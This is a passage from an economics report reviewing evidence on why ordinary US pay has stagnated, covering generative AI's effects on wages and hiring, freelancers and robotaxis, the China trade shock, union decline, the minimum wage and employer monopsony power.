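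Averages for a whole occupation can hide losses like these. Suppose a firm employs 30 juniors at $25 an hour and 70 seniors at $50, for an average of $42.50. If it stops replacing juniors who leave and ends up with 20, the average rises by almost 5 per cent, to $44.44, without anyone getting a raise. This probably happened in computer systems design, where Davis reports that employment fell by 5 per cent after autumn 2022 while average weekly pay rose by 16.7 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent nationally.

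### Pay within the same firm

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) deals best with these problems. It covers industries that rely heavily on office work, such as finance, information and professional services. It compares an occupation near the bottom of the exposure scale (the 10th percentile) with one near the top (the 90th) and finds lower pay in the more exposed occupation on each of three measures. It also uses data from Revelio, a company that collects online CVs and job adverts, to compare occupations within the same firm in the same year.

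| Study | Pay data | Jobs compared | Pay in more exposed jobs, relative to less exposed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edlich and Slok | Federal occupational survey, 2015–25 | 11 occupations with 310 others | −6.7% |
| Davis | Federal wage estimates since autumn 2022 | 205 occupations | No difference |
| Azar and colleagues | Federal occupational survey, 2025 | High and low exposure, office-based industries | −4.9% |
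| Azar and colleagues | Pay stated in job adverts, 2026 | Same, within firms | −8.7% |
| Azar and colleagues | Estimated starting pay, 2026 | Same, within firms | −10.8% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payroll records to June 2026 | Five exposure groups | Little difference in base pay |

Starting pay fell by about 7.5 per cent in junior positions and 3.2 per cent in mid-level ones, with no clear change in senior ones. Pay fell for juniors over 40 as well as for young ones, so the cause seems to be the kind of work and not only the worker's age.

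Exposed workers also became 2.8 percentage points less likely to move straight to another employer in a given year, a fall of more than a quarter. They were no more likely to leave work altogether. Azar and colleagues conclude that AI has left exposed workers with fewer other jobs to move to, which lets employers pay them less without losing them. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, also found that job-switching fell most among highly exposed workers. In their data, the positive link between AI and wage growth weakened markedly once language models arrived.

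The payroll study and this one contradict each other on new recruits. ADP's records show no relation between exposure and young people's starting pay, while the Revelio data show a large one. Payroll records contain what the employer actually paid, whereas Revelio mostly estimates starting pay from things like job title, place and seniority. The adverts avoid that estimation, but the set of adverts that state pay changed just as ChatGPT appeared, because New York City began requiring employers to state pay in adverts in November 2022, and California and Washington State followed in January 2023. Comparing jobs in the same city and year removes part of that distortion. The payroll comparison, however, does not hold the firm constant, and it covers industries that Azar and colleagues left out. The disagreement remains unresolved, because the payroll records measure pay better but the within-firm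 comparison is the better design.

### A survey that changes slowly

Apollo's paper and part of the office-industries study rely on the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, a large federal survey of employers. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the survey, does not encourage using it to track changes over time, according to its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions*. *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, by the labour economist Guy Berger (2026), discusses how the survey should be used in research on AI exposure and wage growth.

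Each year's estimates combine six rounds of the survey from the past three years, with older wages statistically adjusted to bring them up to date. The May 2023 estimates draw on rounds going back to November 2020, and only one of the six took place after ChatGPT's release. That number rose to three for May 2024 and five for May 2025. If AI had lowered pay in some occupations, the effect would appear faintly in the estimates at first and more clearly each year.

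Azar and colleagues found nearly the reverse at the end of their federal series, with an estimated loss of 6.7 per cent in 2024 and 4.9 per cent in 2025. The difference may be noise, but if AI's effect were growing, the 2025 loss should have been larger.

The Bureau also changed its list of occupations between 2019 and 2021, adding a separate category for data scientists, and adopted a new estimation method in 2021. When the Bureau moves people between categories, average pay in an occupation can jump even though no one's pay has changed. Azar and colleagues built consistent categories to limit this problem. Edlich and Slok matched occupations by code and compared them across the whole period since 2015, so their result is more exposed to these changes.

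### Interest rates, over-hiring and data centres

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. Either could explain why programmers' prospects worsened around the time chatbots appeared.

These explanations do not fit the payroll data well. The jobs most sensitive to interest rates are in industries such as construction, where exposure to AI is low, and adjusting for that sensitivity leaves the employment gap between young workers in exposed and less exposed occupations almost unchanged. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations also changes little, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. The pandemic boom does account for part of the decline. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative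 to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost that gain by November 2022. Relative employment has since fallen by about 17 points, to well below its 2018–19 level.

Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the apparent link between AI and hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it made little difference, but Lambert and Schindler found that it accounted for much of the link. Jobs exposed to AI can often be done from home, and managers may be reluctant to train a beginner they rarely meet.

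Changes in pay have possible explanations that do not apply to hiring. The pay gap between more and less exposed workers also widens when the less exposed group does unusually well, as the example of Ashby and Milton showed. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) points out that companies building data centres have been competing for electricians and construction workers, who count as barely exposed. If that competition is pushing up their pay, AI is raising some wages, and the studies would record this as a loss for everyone else.

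Low-paid workers also gained ground quickly after the pandemic, and few of them have jobs that a chatbot can do. This could affect even the comparison within office-based industries, which include the contractors that supply cleaners and security guards. The least exposed tenth of jobs in the study has an exposure score close to zero, so the comparison is probably as much between office staff and cleaners as between two kinds of office worker. However, low-paid workers were already catching up before 2022, and the study found no clear difference in pay trends in that period.

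An effect of AI is still plausible. The losses for junior staff and the fall in job moves are better explained by AI than by interest rates. The size of the pay loss is much less certain than the hiring gap, with estimates for the same three years ranging from zero to about 11 per cent.

### Freelancers on Upwork

AI should affect freelancers sooner than employees, because firms rarely cut salaries or redesign jobs quickly, while a client can stop commissioning blog posts at any time. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* gives this as the reason for looking at online freelance markets, where buyers pay for single tasks.

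Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, in *Who is AI replacing?*, found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts on one large freelancing site for writing and coding jobs that were easy to automate had fallen 21 per cent relative to posts for jobs that rely on manual skills. More freelancers then competed for each remaining job.

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) examines what clients look for when choosing freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang collected 2.26 million contracts won by 49,610 freelancers between January 2021 and March 2026 on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing sites. They trained a statistical model to predict how many contracts each person would win from their profile text, qualifications, past ratings and hourly rate. They then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the predictions, and compared types of work more and less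 exposed to AI.

After ChatGPT's release, clients hiring freelancers for the work most exposed to AI gave about 7.8 per cent less weight to three signals of skill (self-description, qualifications and reputation) and about 1.1 per cent more to price, relative to work with no exposure. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that these shifts had grown to 10.1 and 1.8 per cent by the final year. Freelancers with strong profiles still won more work than others, but by early 2026 their advantage had shrunk by 10.3 per cent. Clients also moved towards cheaper freelancers.

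If a chatbot brings a mediocre writer's work close to a good writer's, a client has less reason to pay for the good writer. Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditisation. The same thing happened to the inventory clerks when software took over the harder part of their job.

Siddiq and Zhang could not check whether freelancers had lowered their rates, because they saw each profile and hourly rate only once, in March 2026. Their data also exclude freelancers who had closed their accounts by then, who may well have been the ones who did worst. The shift towards cheaper freelancers would lower the average price of a job even if nobody changed their rate, but the study does not estimate by how much.

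In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of freelancers in Bangladesh, a woman who does search engine and social media marketing describes clients offering less for a project because AI could do it. Only three participants described such price pressure, so the interviews can show how it works but not how common it is.

In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT conversations with Upwork job posts. Posts for content writing, one of the main uses of ChatGPT, fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025, while video and animation gained market share. In 43 of 63 types of work, market share moved as one would expect if people were using ChatGPT instead of a freelancer.

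Projects involving AI had budgets about 52 per cent higher than other projects of the same type in the same month. They also combined more varied tasks, so the bigger budgets may partly pay for more work. OpenAI and Upwork wrote the report together, and both have an interest in showing that AI creates work for freelancers. But neither company would want to exaggerate the decline in writing.

### Robotaxis

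Driverless taxis threaten platform workers more directly, because they replace the driver. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carried its first paying passengers without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. There is little solid evidence yet on how this has affected drivers' earnings, but the research on Uber fares gives a fair idea of what to expect.

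A driver who logs in for ten hours and spends six of them on jobs might earn $21 for each hour logged in, before vehicle costs. If robotaxis take some of her passengers and she spends only five hours on jobs, she earns $17.50. Some drivers would then leave or work less until hourly earnings rose back towards $21, just as earnings returned to their old level about eight weeks after a change in Uber's fares.

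The damage from robotaxis would show up as fewer drivers and fewer hours, while hourly pay looked much the same, so steady hourly earnings in San Francisco would be poor evidence that robotaxis are harmless. Drivers who cannot easily leave, such as one with three years left on a car lease, would lose most. New York is different because its pay rules would make the companies either pay for drivers' idle time or lock more drivers out of the app.

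### Before and after 2022

Generative AI cannot have caused wage stagnation before 2022 because hardly anyone was using it at work. On the Economic Policy Institute's indexes, about four-fifths of today's gap between productivity and ordinary pay had opened by the end of 2019. Some firms used older kinds of AI before then, for tasks such as spotting fraud or recommending products, but on far too small a scale to move the median wage.

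AI may be part of the reason for weak pay since 2022, but its effect on the workforce as a whole looks small so far. Even if Apollo's figure of 6.7 per cent were right, it would apply to 3.7 per cent of workers and lower average pay by 0.25 per cent, or 6 cents on a wage of $24 an hour. The office-industries study suggests a larger effect. If half of all workers had lost 5 per cent, average pay would be 2.5 per cent lower, or 60 cents an hour. That would be a serious loss over three years, but small beside the $9 shortfall in the median wage.

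Both sums assume that less exposed workers neither gained nor lost. All these studies measure relative effects, and Azar and colleagues say theirs does not capture the effect on the whole labour market. If AI makes firms more productive and prices fall, real wages could rise for everyone while exposed workers fall behind. The record-low labour share of 2026 does not show AI's overall effect on wages, because rising prices can explain it.

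The longer-run risk is to people starting their careers. Young Americans have typically got much of their early raises by changing employers, and exposed workers now do that much less often. Others never get the first job where they would have learned the trade. Those losses would build up over ten or twenty years, and a comparison of hourly pay in 2022 and 2026 would miss most of them.

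## How much does trade explain?

Trade could hold down ordinary workers' pay in much the same way as automation. A furniture worker can lose work to a Chinese factory much as a payroll clerk can lose it to software. In both cases the task is done more cheaply, prices fall, and the worker has to look for another job. Trade also affected some of the same industries as automation in the same years.

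### How trade can lower pay

Suppose a Chinese firm can deliver a chair for $60 and an American factory has to charge $80. Shops buy the Chinese chair and the factory closes, which affects pay across the local area in the same way as when machines displace workers. In *offshoring*, a company keeps its brand and designers at home but has its chairs made, or its bookkeeping done, abroad.

Trade can also lower wages when an employer only threatens to move. Suppose workers at a parts plant earn $28 an hour, and moving the work to Mexico would cost the company as much as paying them $25. If managers make that clear, the workers may settle for $25. Trade would then have cut their pay by $3 an hour without any plant closing or any goods being imported.

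Other people gain from trade. Cheaper chairs raise the real wage of everyone who buys chairs, firms that use foreign parts can lower their prices and sell more, and exporters hire people when their foreign customers get richer.

### The China shock

US imports of Chinese goods rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, in 2007 dollars. China opened its economy to foreign trade and investment in the 1990s and joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Economists call the resulting surge in its exports the China shock.

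Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared the same 722 commuting zones that Acemoglu and Restrepo later used for robots. To measure a zone's exposure, they worked out the following for every industry and added up the results:

(zone's share of the industry's national jobs) × (growth in US imports of its products from China) ÷ (number of workers in the zone)

If a zone with 50,000 workers has 2 per cent of the country's furniture jobs, and furniture imports from China grow by $5 billion, its exposure is $100 million ÷ 50,000, or $2,000 per worker.

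Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything, which would help local factories too. To isolate the growth that came from China's side, Autor and colleagues predicted each zone's exposure from what eight other rich countries, including Japan, Germany and Australia, bought from China. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, they estimated these effects relative to less exposed zones:

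| Outcome, 1990–2007 | All | Some college | No college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working-age adults with a manufacturing job | −0.60 points | −0.59 | −0.58 |
| Share with another job | −0.18 (not significant) | +0.17 (not significant) | −0.53 |
| Share unemployed | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.28 |
| Share neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 | +0.30 | +0.83 |
| Average weekly earnings | −0.76% | −0.76% | −0.81% |

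People with no college education lost nearly three times as many jobs as people with at least some, but the earnings of those still in work fell by about the same percentage in both groups. Chinese imports therefore don't easily explain the growing pay gap between graduates and everyone else, at least within a given area.

Average earnings did not measurably fall in manufacturing, but they fell by 0.76 per cent in other sectors. Factories may have laid off their lowest-paid workers first, which would raise the average among those who remained. The people who left then looked for work in shops and construction just as local families had less to spend.

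### Harm that outlasted the shock

Growth in China's share of the American market slowed around 2010, so researchers can check whether the places it hurt have recovered. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that manufacturing jobs, the employment rate and income per person were all still lower in exposed zones in 2019. Government benefits replaced very little of the lost income. Zones with few graduates, or with most of their factories in a handful of industries, did worst.

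Textbook theory predicts that people will leave places hit by import competition, but the population fell only among immigrants and American-born adults aged 25 to 39. New jobs in other industries were also expected, but *The China shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016), a review of the research, found that offsetting job gains had "yet to materialize".

### Places recovered, but with different people

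The gains did arrive in the 2010s. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, linked the pay records that employers file for unemployment insurance to census and tax data in 43 states, which let them follow individuals as well as areas from 2000 to 2019. They reported effects for a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average, which means clearly but not extremely so. The job counts below are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000:

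| Effect in a more exposed zone | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of current working-age residents with a job | −1.4 points | −1.0 point (not significant) |

The manufacturing loss by 2019 was about one factory job in seven. Other employers more than replaced those jobs, but the share of residents in work was still lower because the working-age population had grown by about 5 per cent more than elsewhere.

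That population growth is odd for a place in economic trouble. Autor and colleagues suggest that retired factory workers stayed, that their pensions and Medicare paid for clinics and pharmacies, and that newcomers moved in to staff them. But when they adjusted for earlier population patterns, the extra growth shrank to about 3 per cent. Some of these zones might have grown anyway, in which case trade explains fewer of the new jobs.

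Former factory workers filled only about 6 per cent of the extra jobs outside manufacturing. Graduates accounted for nearly all the net gain in employment, and women for almost three-quarters of it. Many of the new workers were young Hispanic Americans or immigrants in their first American job. They worked mostly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants.

The new jobs also paid worse. More than 80 per cent of the lost factory jobs were in the middle or top third of the earnings scale, while 62 per cent of the net gain in jobs was in the bottom third. In 2000, 84 per cent of manufacturing workers were in industries that paid above-average wages for equally able people, compared with 39 per cent of workers outside manufacturing. That premium is close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a rent, so imports seem to have destroyed the same kind of job that automation did.

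People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 had mostly caught up in employment by 2019 but had not fully recovered their lost earnings. Those who started in the bottom or middle third of earners became less likely to reach the top third. In the middle third, most of this setback fell on people still working in manufacturing in the same zone, so even those who kept a factory job missed some of the raises they could have expected. The best-paid workers had nearly caught up by 2019.

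These workers also became less likely to take a job in another zone. Family ties, falling house prices and a lack of better places to go could all explain that, and the data cannot separate them. Factories shrank mainly by hiring fewer young people.

### Exports, parts and the exposure measure

Robert Feenstra and colleagues found that globalisation on balance added manufacturing jobs in the United States in the 2000s, because exports grew too. Autor and colleagues reply that this is hard to reconcile with the collapse of manufacturing employment in those years. But automation could have caused the collapse while exports softened it, which weakens their reply. Their evidence on trade with China itself is stronger. China bought only $57 billion of American goods in 2007, and their results were similar when they subtracted those exports from imports in a 2013 study.

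Cheap parts can create jobs in the firms that buy them. In Japan, areas specialising in industries with fast-growing Chinese imports gained jobs, because many of those imports were components for Japanese factories. American studies have found no such benefit. Industries that bought from the sectors competing with China neither gained nor lost jobs, and leaving imported components out of the exposure measure made little difference to the main results.

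The exposure measure is more open to doubt. When other countries' purchases are not used to predict American imports, the estimated loss of manufacturing jobs per $1,000 falls from 0.60 points to 0.17. Autor and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the difference to imprecise employment data and the rest to strong American demand, which raises imports and factory jobs together. That explanation is reasonable, but most of the estimate then depends on the correction.

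The correction could also go wrong if automation was weakening the same industries in every rich country and so letting Chinese goods in. Autor and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. But zones later hit hard by Chinese imports had not been losing manufacturing jobs unusually fast in the 1970s or 1980s, and the estimate barely changed when they controlled for each zone's share of routine jobs. The American robot study also found its effect after controlling for Chinese imports, so robots and Chinese imports seem to have done separate damage.

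### Germany gained jobs

Germany traded more with China over the same years, and also with Eastern Europe after the Iron Curtain fell. Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum (2013), in *The Rise of the East and the Far East*, measured each German region's exposure to imports using the method from the American research, and added a matching measure for exports. Between 1988 and 2008, regions that made goods such as textiles and toys lost jobs, as in the United States, but regions that made cars and machinery gained more jobs than those regions lost. Dauth and colleagues estimate that the trade created about 493,000 additional full-time jobs overall.

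The total is a rough national estimate based on differences between regions. Still, exports clearly explain the contrast with America. German exports to Eastern Europe rose from €13 billion to €134 billion, more than imports from there, and exports to China grew tenfold. German factories made the equipment and cars that buyers in these growing economies wanted.

In *Adjusting to Globalization in Germany*, Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum studied 2.4 million manufacturing workers. They found that exports raised earnings, most of all for the highly skilled, while imports mostly hurt the low-skilled. So trade can add jobs across a country and still widen the earnings gap between its high-skilled and low-skilled workers.

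### How much of the American stagnation?

Imports from China per worker rose by about $1,140 in the average American zone in the 1990s and by another $1,840 from 2000 to 2007. At 0.76 per cent per $1,000, that lowers average earnings by

2.98 × 0.76 = 2.3 per cent

or 54 cents on a wage of $24 an hour, against a shortfall in the median wage of about $9. Autor and colleagues estimate that only about half the import growth came from China's own rise, and on that basis the loss is 26 cents.

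This calculation treats a relative effect as a national loss. Cheaper Chinese goods raised real wages in exposed and unexposed zones alike, and lost factory jobs may have lowered pay in places that never had a factory. Economists using models of the whole economy usually find a small overall gain for the United States. I would not rely heavily on that result, because these models produce only about a quarter of the regional differences in income that Autor and colleagues observed. Even with generous estimates of the savings to shoppers, a substantial number of zones ended up with lower real incomes.

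The surge in Chinese imports coincided with one period of wage stagnation, from late 2002 to 2008, when ordinary pay nearly stopped growing and productivity outgrew it by about 7 per cent. The imports of 2000–07 would account for roughly 1.4 percentage points of that gap.

Trade does not fit the longest part of the wage stagnation, the fall in real pay between 1973 and 1996. In 1991 Chinese goods made up only 0.6 per cent of American spending on goods, and all low-income countries together supplied 9 per cent of manufactured imports. Imports in the 1970s and 1980s came mostly from countries with high or middling wages. George Borjas and Valerie Ramey linked the growing trade deficits of the 1980s to job losses in durable manufacturing, which includes cars and steel. Those jobs paid well, so the damage to blue-collar men may have been considerable. According to research cited by Autor and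 colleagues, trade had a modest effect on the overall wage structure in the 1980s and technology had a larger one.

Trade with Mexico is a smaller case. John McLaren and Shushanik Hakobyan found that the North American Free Trade Agreement, which took effect in 1994, had no substantial effect on local labour markets as a whole, but that wages grew more slowly in the industries that competed with Mexican goods.

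The evidence on offshoring is thinner and more mixed. Runjuan Liu and Daniel Trefler found that sending service work to China and India between 1996 and 2006 hardly affected Americans' jobs or earnings. Avraham Ebenstein and colleagues found slower wage growth in occupations where multinationals had moved production abroad. Across the commuting zones, having more jobs that could in principle move abroad did not predict a larger loss of manufacturing work. Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose measure picks up some offshoring along with automation, attribute a smaller role to offshoring than to automation.

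None of these studies measures the loss at the plant whose workers accepted $25 an hour to keep it open. In the data, those workers would appear to have less bargaining power, and a researcher could easily attribute the loss to a weak union.

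## How much do weaker unions, lower minimum wages and employers' power explain?

The parts-plant workers who accepted $25 an hour to keep their jobs in the country might have refused if they had belonged to a strong union or could have moved to a good employer nearby. The Economic Policy Institute and a growing number of academic economists think that American workers have become less able to refuse such offers since the 1970s, and that this has held down their pay more than automation has.

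### Union members and their pay

American unions had 14.7 million members in 2025, or 10.0 per cent of employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members Summary* (2026). In 1983, the first year with comparable data, they had 17.7 million, or 20.1 per cent. The share of men in unions fell from 24.7 to 10.4 per cent over that period, and the share of women from 14.6 to 9.6 per cent. In 2025, 5.9 per cent of private-sector employees belonged to a union, compared with 32.9 per cent in the public sector.

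In 2025 the median full-time union member earned $1,404 a week, about 20 per cent more than the median non-member's $1,174. Some of that gap comes from differences in who is unionised and in which industries. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) compared households with similar education and other characteristics, and found that those with a union member had 10 to 20 per cent more income. The premium was larger for less-educated and non-white households, and it hardly changed between the 1930s and recent decades.

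Paying a premium of that size to fewer people would not have lowered average pay much. If 10 per cent of employees had each lost a 15 per cent premium, average pay would be 1.5 per cent lower, or 36 cents on a wage of $24 an hour. Weaker unions can explain much of the $9 shortfall in the median wage only if unions also raised the pay of non-members.

### Unions and inequality since the 1930s

The official household survey did not ask about union membership until 1973, when unions were already shrinking. To study earlier years, Farber and colleagues used more than 500 opinion polls from 1936 to 1986, mostly by Gallup, which had asked whether anyone in the household belonged to a union. The polls cover about 980,000 respondents. In the late 1930s, between 11 and 15 per cent of households had a union member. That share roughly doubled during the Second World War and peaked in the early 1950s.

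Farber and colleagues then estimated what household incomes would have been if every union household had received the income of a similar non-union one. By this method, the growth of unions explains over a quarter of the fall in income inequality between 1936 and 1968, and their decline explains over a tenth of the rise since. Both estimates leave out any effect unions have on non-union pay, so they may be too low.

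To test whether inequality fell in those years for other reasons that also helped unions, the study used two changes in federal policy. The Wagner Act of 1935 legalised union organising, and the wartime National War Labor Board promoted unions at firms with defence contracts. Both affected some states more than others because of the industries already there. In the states they affected most, union membership rose permanently and inequality fell. Defence production alone does not seem to have caused this, since the surge in military orders during the Korean War, which came without the same support for unions, neither raised membership nor reduced inequality.

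This is the best evidence that unions themselves narrowed income gaps, because law and war drove the growth in union membership. But that growth took place in the 1940s, when most union households had relatively little education, so the decline of unions after 1980 may have had an effect of a different size.

### Firms that paid more to keep unions out

Suppose a unionised factory pays $25 an hour and a non-union factory nearby would otherwise pay $20. The non-union factory's managers might offer $22 to discourage staff from organising. Economists call this the *threat effect*. If the union at the first factory collapses, the second can cut pay to $20, and its workers lose $2 an hour even though they never belonged to the union.

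Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2021), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages*, estimated the threat effect for 1979 to 2017, meaning how much more non-union workers earn where more of their industry belongs to unions. They split the wage scale at 57 points and estimated how likely a worker was to earn more than each amount, given the worker's characteristics, the minimum wage, and the union membership rate in the same industry and state.

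Weaker unions affected non-union pay about as much as they directly affected members' pay. Among men, the direct effect on members explains 20 per cent of the growth in the gap between the 90th percentile and the median wage. Including the effect on non-union pay, known as the threat effect, raises that share to 40 per cent. Weaker unions and lower minimum wages together explain 53 per cent of the rise in overall wage inequality among men and 28 per cent among women.

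These shares describe the gap between ordinary and high earners. For pay itself, Mishel and Bivens report an unpublished calculation with the same model, in which the decline of unions lowered the median wage by 7.9 per cent between 1979 and 2017, and the median man's wage by 11.6 per cent. On a wage of $24, a 7.9 per cent loss is about $1.90 an hour, or roughly a fifth of the $9 shortfall. That is more than the effects described in this report for Chinese imports, gig platforms or generative AI, though much of it depends on the threat effect.

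### Did machines and imports weaken the unions?

Some of the pay losses attributed to weaker unions could be due to automation or trade. Suppose factories provide 30 per cent of a country's jobs and 40 per cent of their workers belong to unions, compared with 10 per cent of workers elsewhere. Overall membership is 19 per cent. If robots and imports cut factories' share of jobs to 10 per cent, overall membership falls to 13 per cent, even though no law has changed and no employer has fought a union. Blaming the resulting pay losses on weaker unions would miss the original cause.

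Mishel and Bivens attribute less than a fifth of the decline in private-sector bargaining to automation and globalisation, and most of the rest to more aggressive anti-union practices that weak labour law allowed. Mishel co-wrote the study behind that figure, so it is not an independent check.

Trucking supports the view that weaker unions held down pay. American delivery routes can't be moved to China, and trucks still needed drivers throughout the period. After Congress deregulated the industry around 1980, trucking unions shrank sharply. Heavy-truck drivers' average annual pay, adjusted for inflation, fell 20 per cent, from $55,500 in 1979 to $44,500 in 2017. Some of that fall probably came from new firms competing for freight, which would have lowered pay even if the unions had stayed strong.

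Fortin and colleagues allow for steady trends in each industry and each state, so the gradual automation of car-making nationwide should not distort their results. A change that hit one industry in one state, such as a wave of plant closures in Michigan, could still distort them. They tried to use new laws that weakened unions in Indiana, Michigan and Wisconsin as a cleaner test, but had too little data to get a clear answer.

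High union pay can also give firms more reason to automate. A welder who lost a union job to a robot might have kept it at lower pay, or kept both the job and the pay if the robot had been worse. Because his loss depended on both the union wage and the robot's quality, no statistical method can attribute it to just one of them.

### The minimum wage

The federal minimum wage lost more than 30 per cent of its purchasing power in the 1980s, because Congress left it unchanged while prices rose. Full-time work at the minimum paid 45.7 per cent of the median full-time wage in 1979 and 33.3 per cent in 2017.

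Low-paid workers' wages fell at the same time. Gould and Fast's figures show a 16 per cent drop between 1979 and 1987 in the 10th-percentile wage, which a tenth of workers earn less than. That wage did not reliably pass its 1979 level until 2015.

The minimum wage also affects people who earn slightly above it, because employers like to keep a difference between new and experienced staff. Economists disagree about how far up the pay scale this effect reaches. A single federal minimum matters more in low-wage states than in high-wage ones, so David Lee (1999) compared how far low wages were below the median in each state with how far the minimum was below it. He concluded that the falling minimum explained almost all the growth in the gap between low and median wages in the 1980s. Autor, Manning and Smith (2016) pointed out that survey errors can distort this comparison. If a survey overstates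 a state's median wage by $1, both low wages and the minimum appear $1 further below it, so the two gaps grow together even if the minimum has no effect. After correcting for this, they found that the minimum had a much smaller effect on wages above it.

Fortin and colleagues' method avoids that problem. They found spillovers about as large as Lee's in the 1980s and smaller ones later. This may explain part of the disagreement, because Autor and colleagues relied on data from after the 1980s. With spillovers included, the falling minimum explains two-thirds of the growth in inequality in the bottom half of women's wages. The analysis assumes that minimum wages do not affect how many people have jobs. If the high minimum of 1979 had kept some low-paid people out of work, they would be missing from that year's wage data, and wages at the bottom would look higher than they were.

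Even on the larger estimates, the decline in the minimum wage explains little about the median worker's pay. Mishel and Bivens calculate that it lowered the 10th-percentile wage by 16.7 per cent by 2017 but did not lower the median.

### Paying less than a worker's output is worth

*Monopsony power* is an employer's ability to pay less than workers' output is worth because they cannot easily leave. Suppose a nursing home has 20 care assistants, each of whom brings in $25 an hour, and pays them $20. To attract a 21st it would have to offer $20.25, and to be fair to the others it would have to raise their pay too. The extra assistant would therefore cost

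$20.25 + 20 × $0.25 = $25.25

an hour, which is more than the $25 she would bring in. The home stays at 20 assistants and keeps paying $20, even though it would gladly employ more people at that wage.

If a union contract or a law sets the wage at $22, an extra assistant costs the home $22 because everyone already earns that, so it hires everyone willing to work at that wage. If each additional 25 cents attracts one more assistant, that is 28 people. Pay and employment both rise, but at a wage above $25 the home would lose money on every assistant and cut jobs.

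How much an employer can hold down pay depends on how many workers a raise attracts. In the example, 1 per cent more pay brings in about 4 per cent more staff. For a firm that makes the most of its position, the general rule is

wage ÷ value of the worker's output = e ÷ (1 + e)

where e is the percentage rise in staff from a 1 per cent raise. With e at 4 the wage is 80 per cent of the value, or $20 out of $25. If workers moved instantly for a penny, e would be enormous and the wage would be almost the full $25.

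### Towns with few employers

The obvious source of monopsony power is a shortage of employers. Economists measure this by squaring each employer's percentage share of local jobs or vacancies and adding up the results. Four employers with equal shares give a total of 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a single employer gives 10,000.

*It's not just monopoly and monopsony* (Bivens, Mishel and Schmitt, 2018), from the Economic Policy Institute, reviewed research on employers' power when most of it was new. One of the two studies it describes in detail, Azar, Marinescu and Steinbaum (2017), used job adverts for 26 occupations in 681 local areas. Moving from an area with fairly many employers (the 25th percentile of concentration) to one with fairly few (the 75th) was associated with 5 per cent lower advertised pay. The difference was 17 per cent under a method meant to isolate the effect of concentration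 from other local changes.

Benmelech, Bergman and Kim (2018) compared factories owned by the same company in the same year, from 1977 to 2009, in places with more or fewer rival employers. This removes differences in pay policy between companies. Employer concentration one standard deviation above average lowered wages by 1 to 2 per cent. The effect roughly doubled between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, and it was much weaker where workers had unions. That fits the nursing home, where a contract removes the employer's reason to hold down pay.

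Employer concentration may hurt a particular town without explaining a national trend. Most local job markets are concentrated, but the concentrated ones are mostly small and rural. In a later study, Azar and his co-authors found that only 17 per cent of American workers were in highly concentrated markets and another 6 per cent in moderately concentrated ones.

Employer concentration can only have slowed wage growth if it increased. Benmelech and colleagues found a rise of only 5.8 per cent in manufacturing over about three decades. Bivens and colleagues combined that rise with the larger wage effects estimated from job adverts and got a wage loss of around 1.1 per cent between 1979 and 2014, or 26 cents on a $24 wage. This is about 3.5 per cent of the gap between productivity and median pay. Services might have become more concentrated than factories, but a study by Kevin Rinz, cited by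 Mishel and Bivens, found that local labour markets have become less concentrated overall.

Firms with fewer competitors for customers could also have held down real wages by charging higher prices and keeping the profit. Bivens and colleagues estimate that this explains less than a tenth of the gap, even on assumptions they consider generous. Stansbury and Summers also argue that widespread monopoly pricing should have raised inflation and unemployment, while a loss of worker power should have lowered both, which fits recent decades better.

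### Employer power without concentration

Arindrajit Dube's case rests on a broader idea of monopsony, in which an employer has some power over pay even in a city full of rivals because changing jobs is difficult. A care assistant may not know what other homes pay, depend on one bus route, or need a shift that ends before school does. Some employers make it harder to leave, for example with contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor.

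Researchers can estimate employers' power over wages from how strongly quitting and hiring respond to pay. Mishel and Bivens summarise studies, several by Dube, in which employers pay 20 to 50 per cent less than workers' output is worth. In a study by Douglas Webber, the median firm's responsiveness, e, was 0.85, which the formula e/(1 + e) turns into a wage of 46 per cent of the value of workers' output. Workers receive more than half of all production income, so estimates at this extreme are hard to believe unless the formula overstates how fully firms use their power.

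Employers' power slows wage growth only if it increases. If a nursing home had paid its assistants 80 per cent of what they brought in throughout the past fifty years, their pay would have grown as fast as their output. Two studies found that employers' power has grown since the late 1990s, and another found it stable from 2003 to 2012.

Mishel and Bivens therefore attribute the change to workers' weaker position. Employers have always had this power, they argue, but unions, minimum wages and low unemployment used to keep them from using it. In the example, the contract that set pay at $22 disappears and the wage gradually falls back to $20, although the home is no more powerful than before. The theory is coherent but hard to test with data on employers alone. A better test would be a period in which workers suddenly found it easier to leave their jobs.

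### The pandemic as a test

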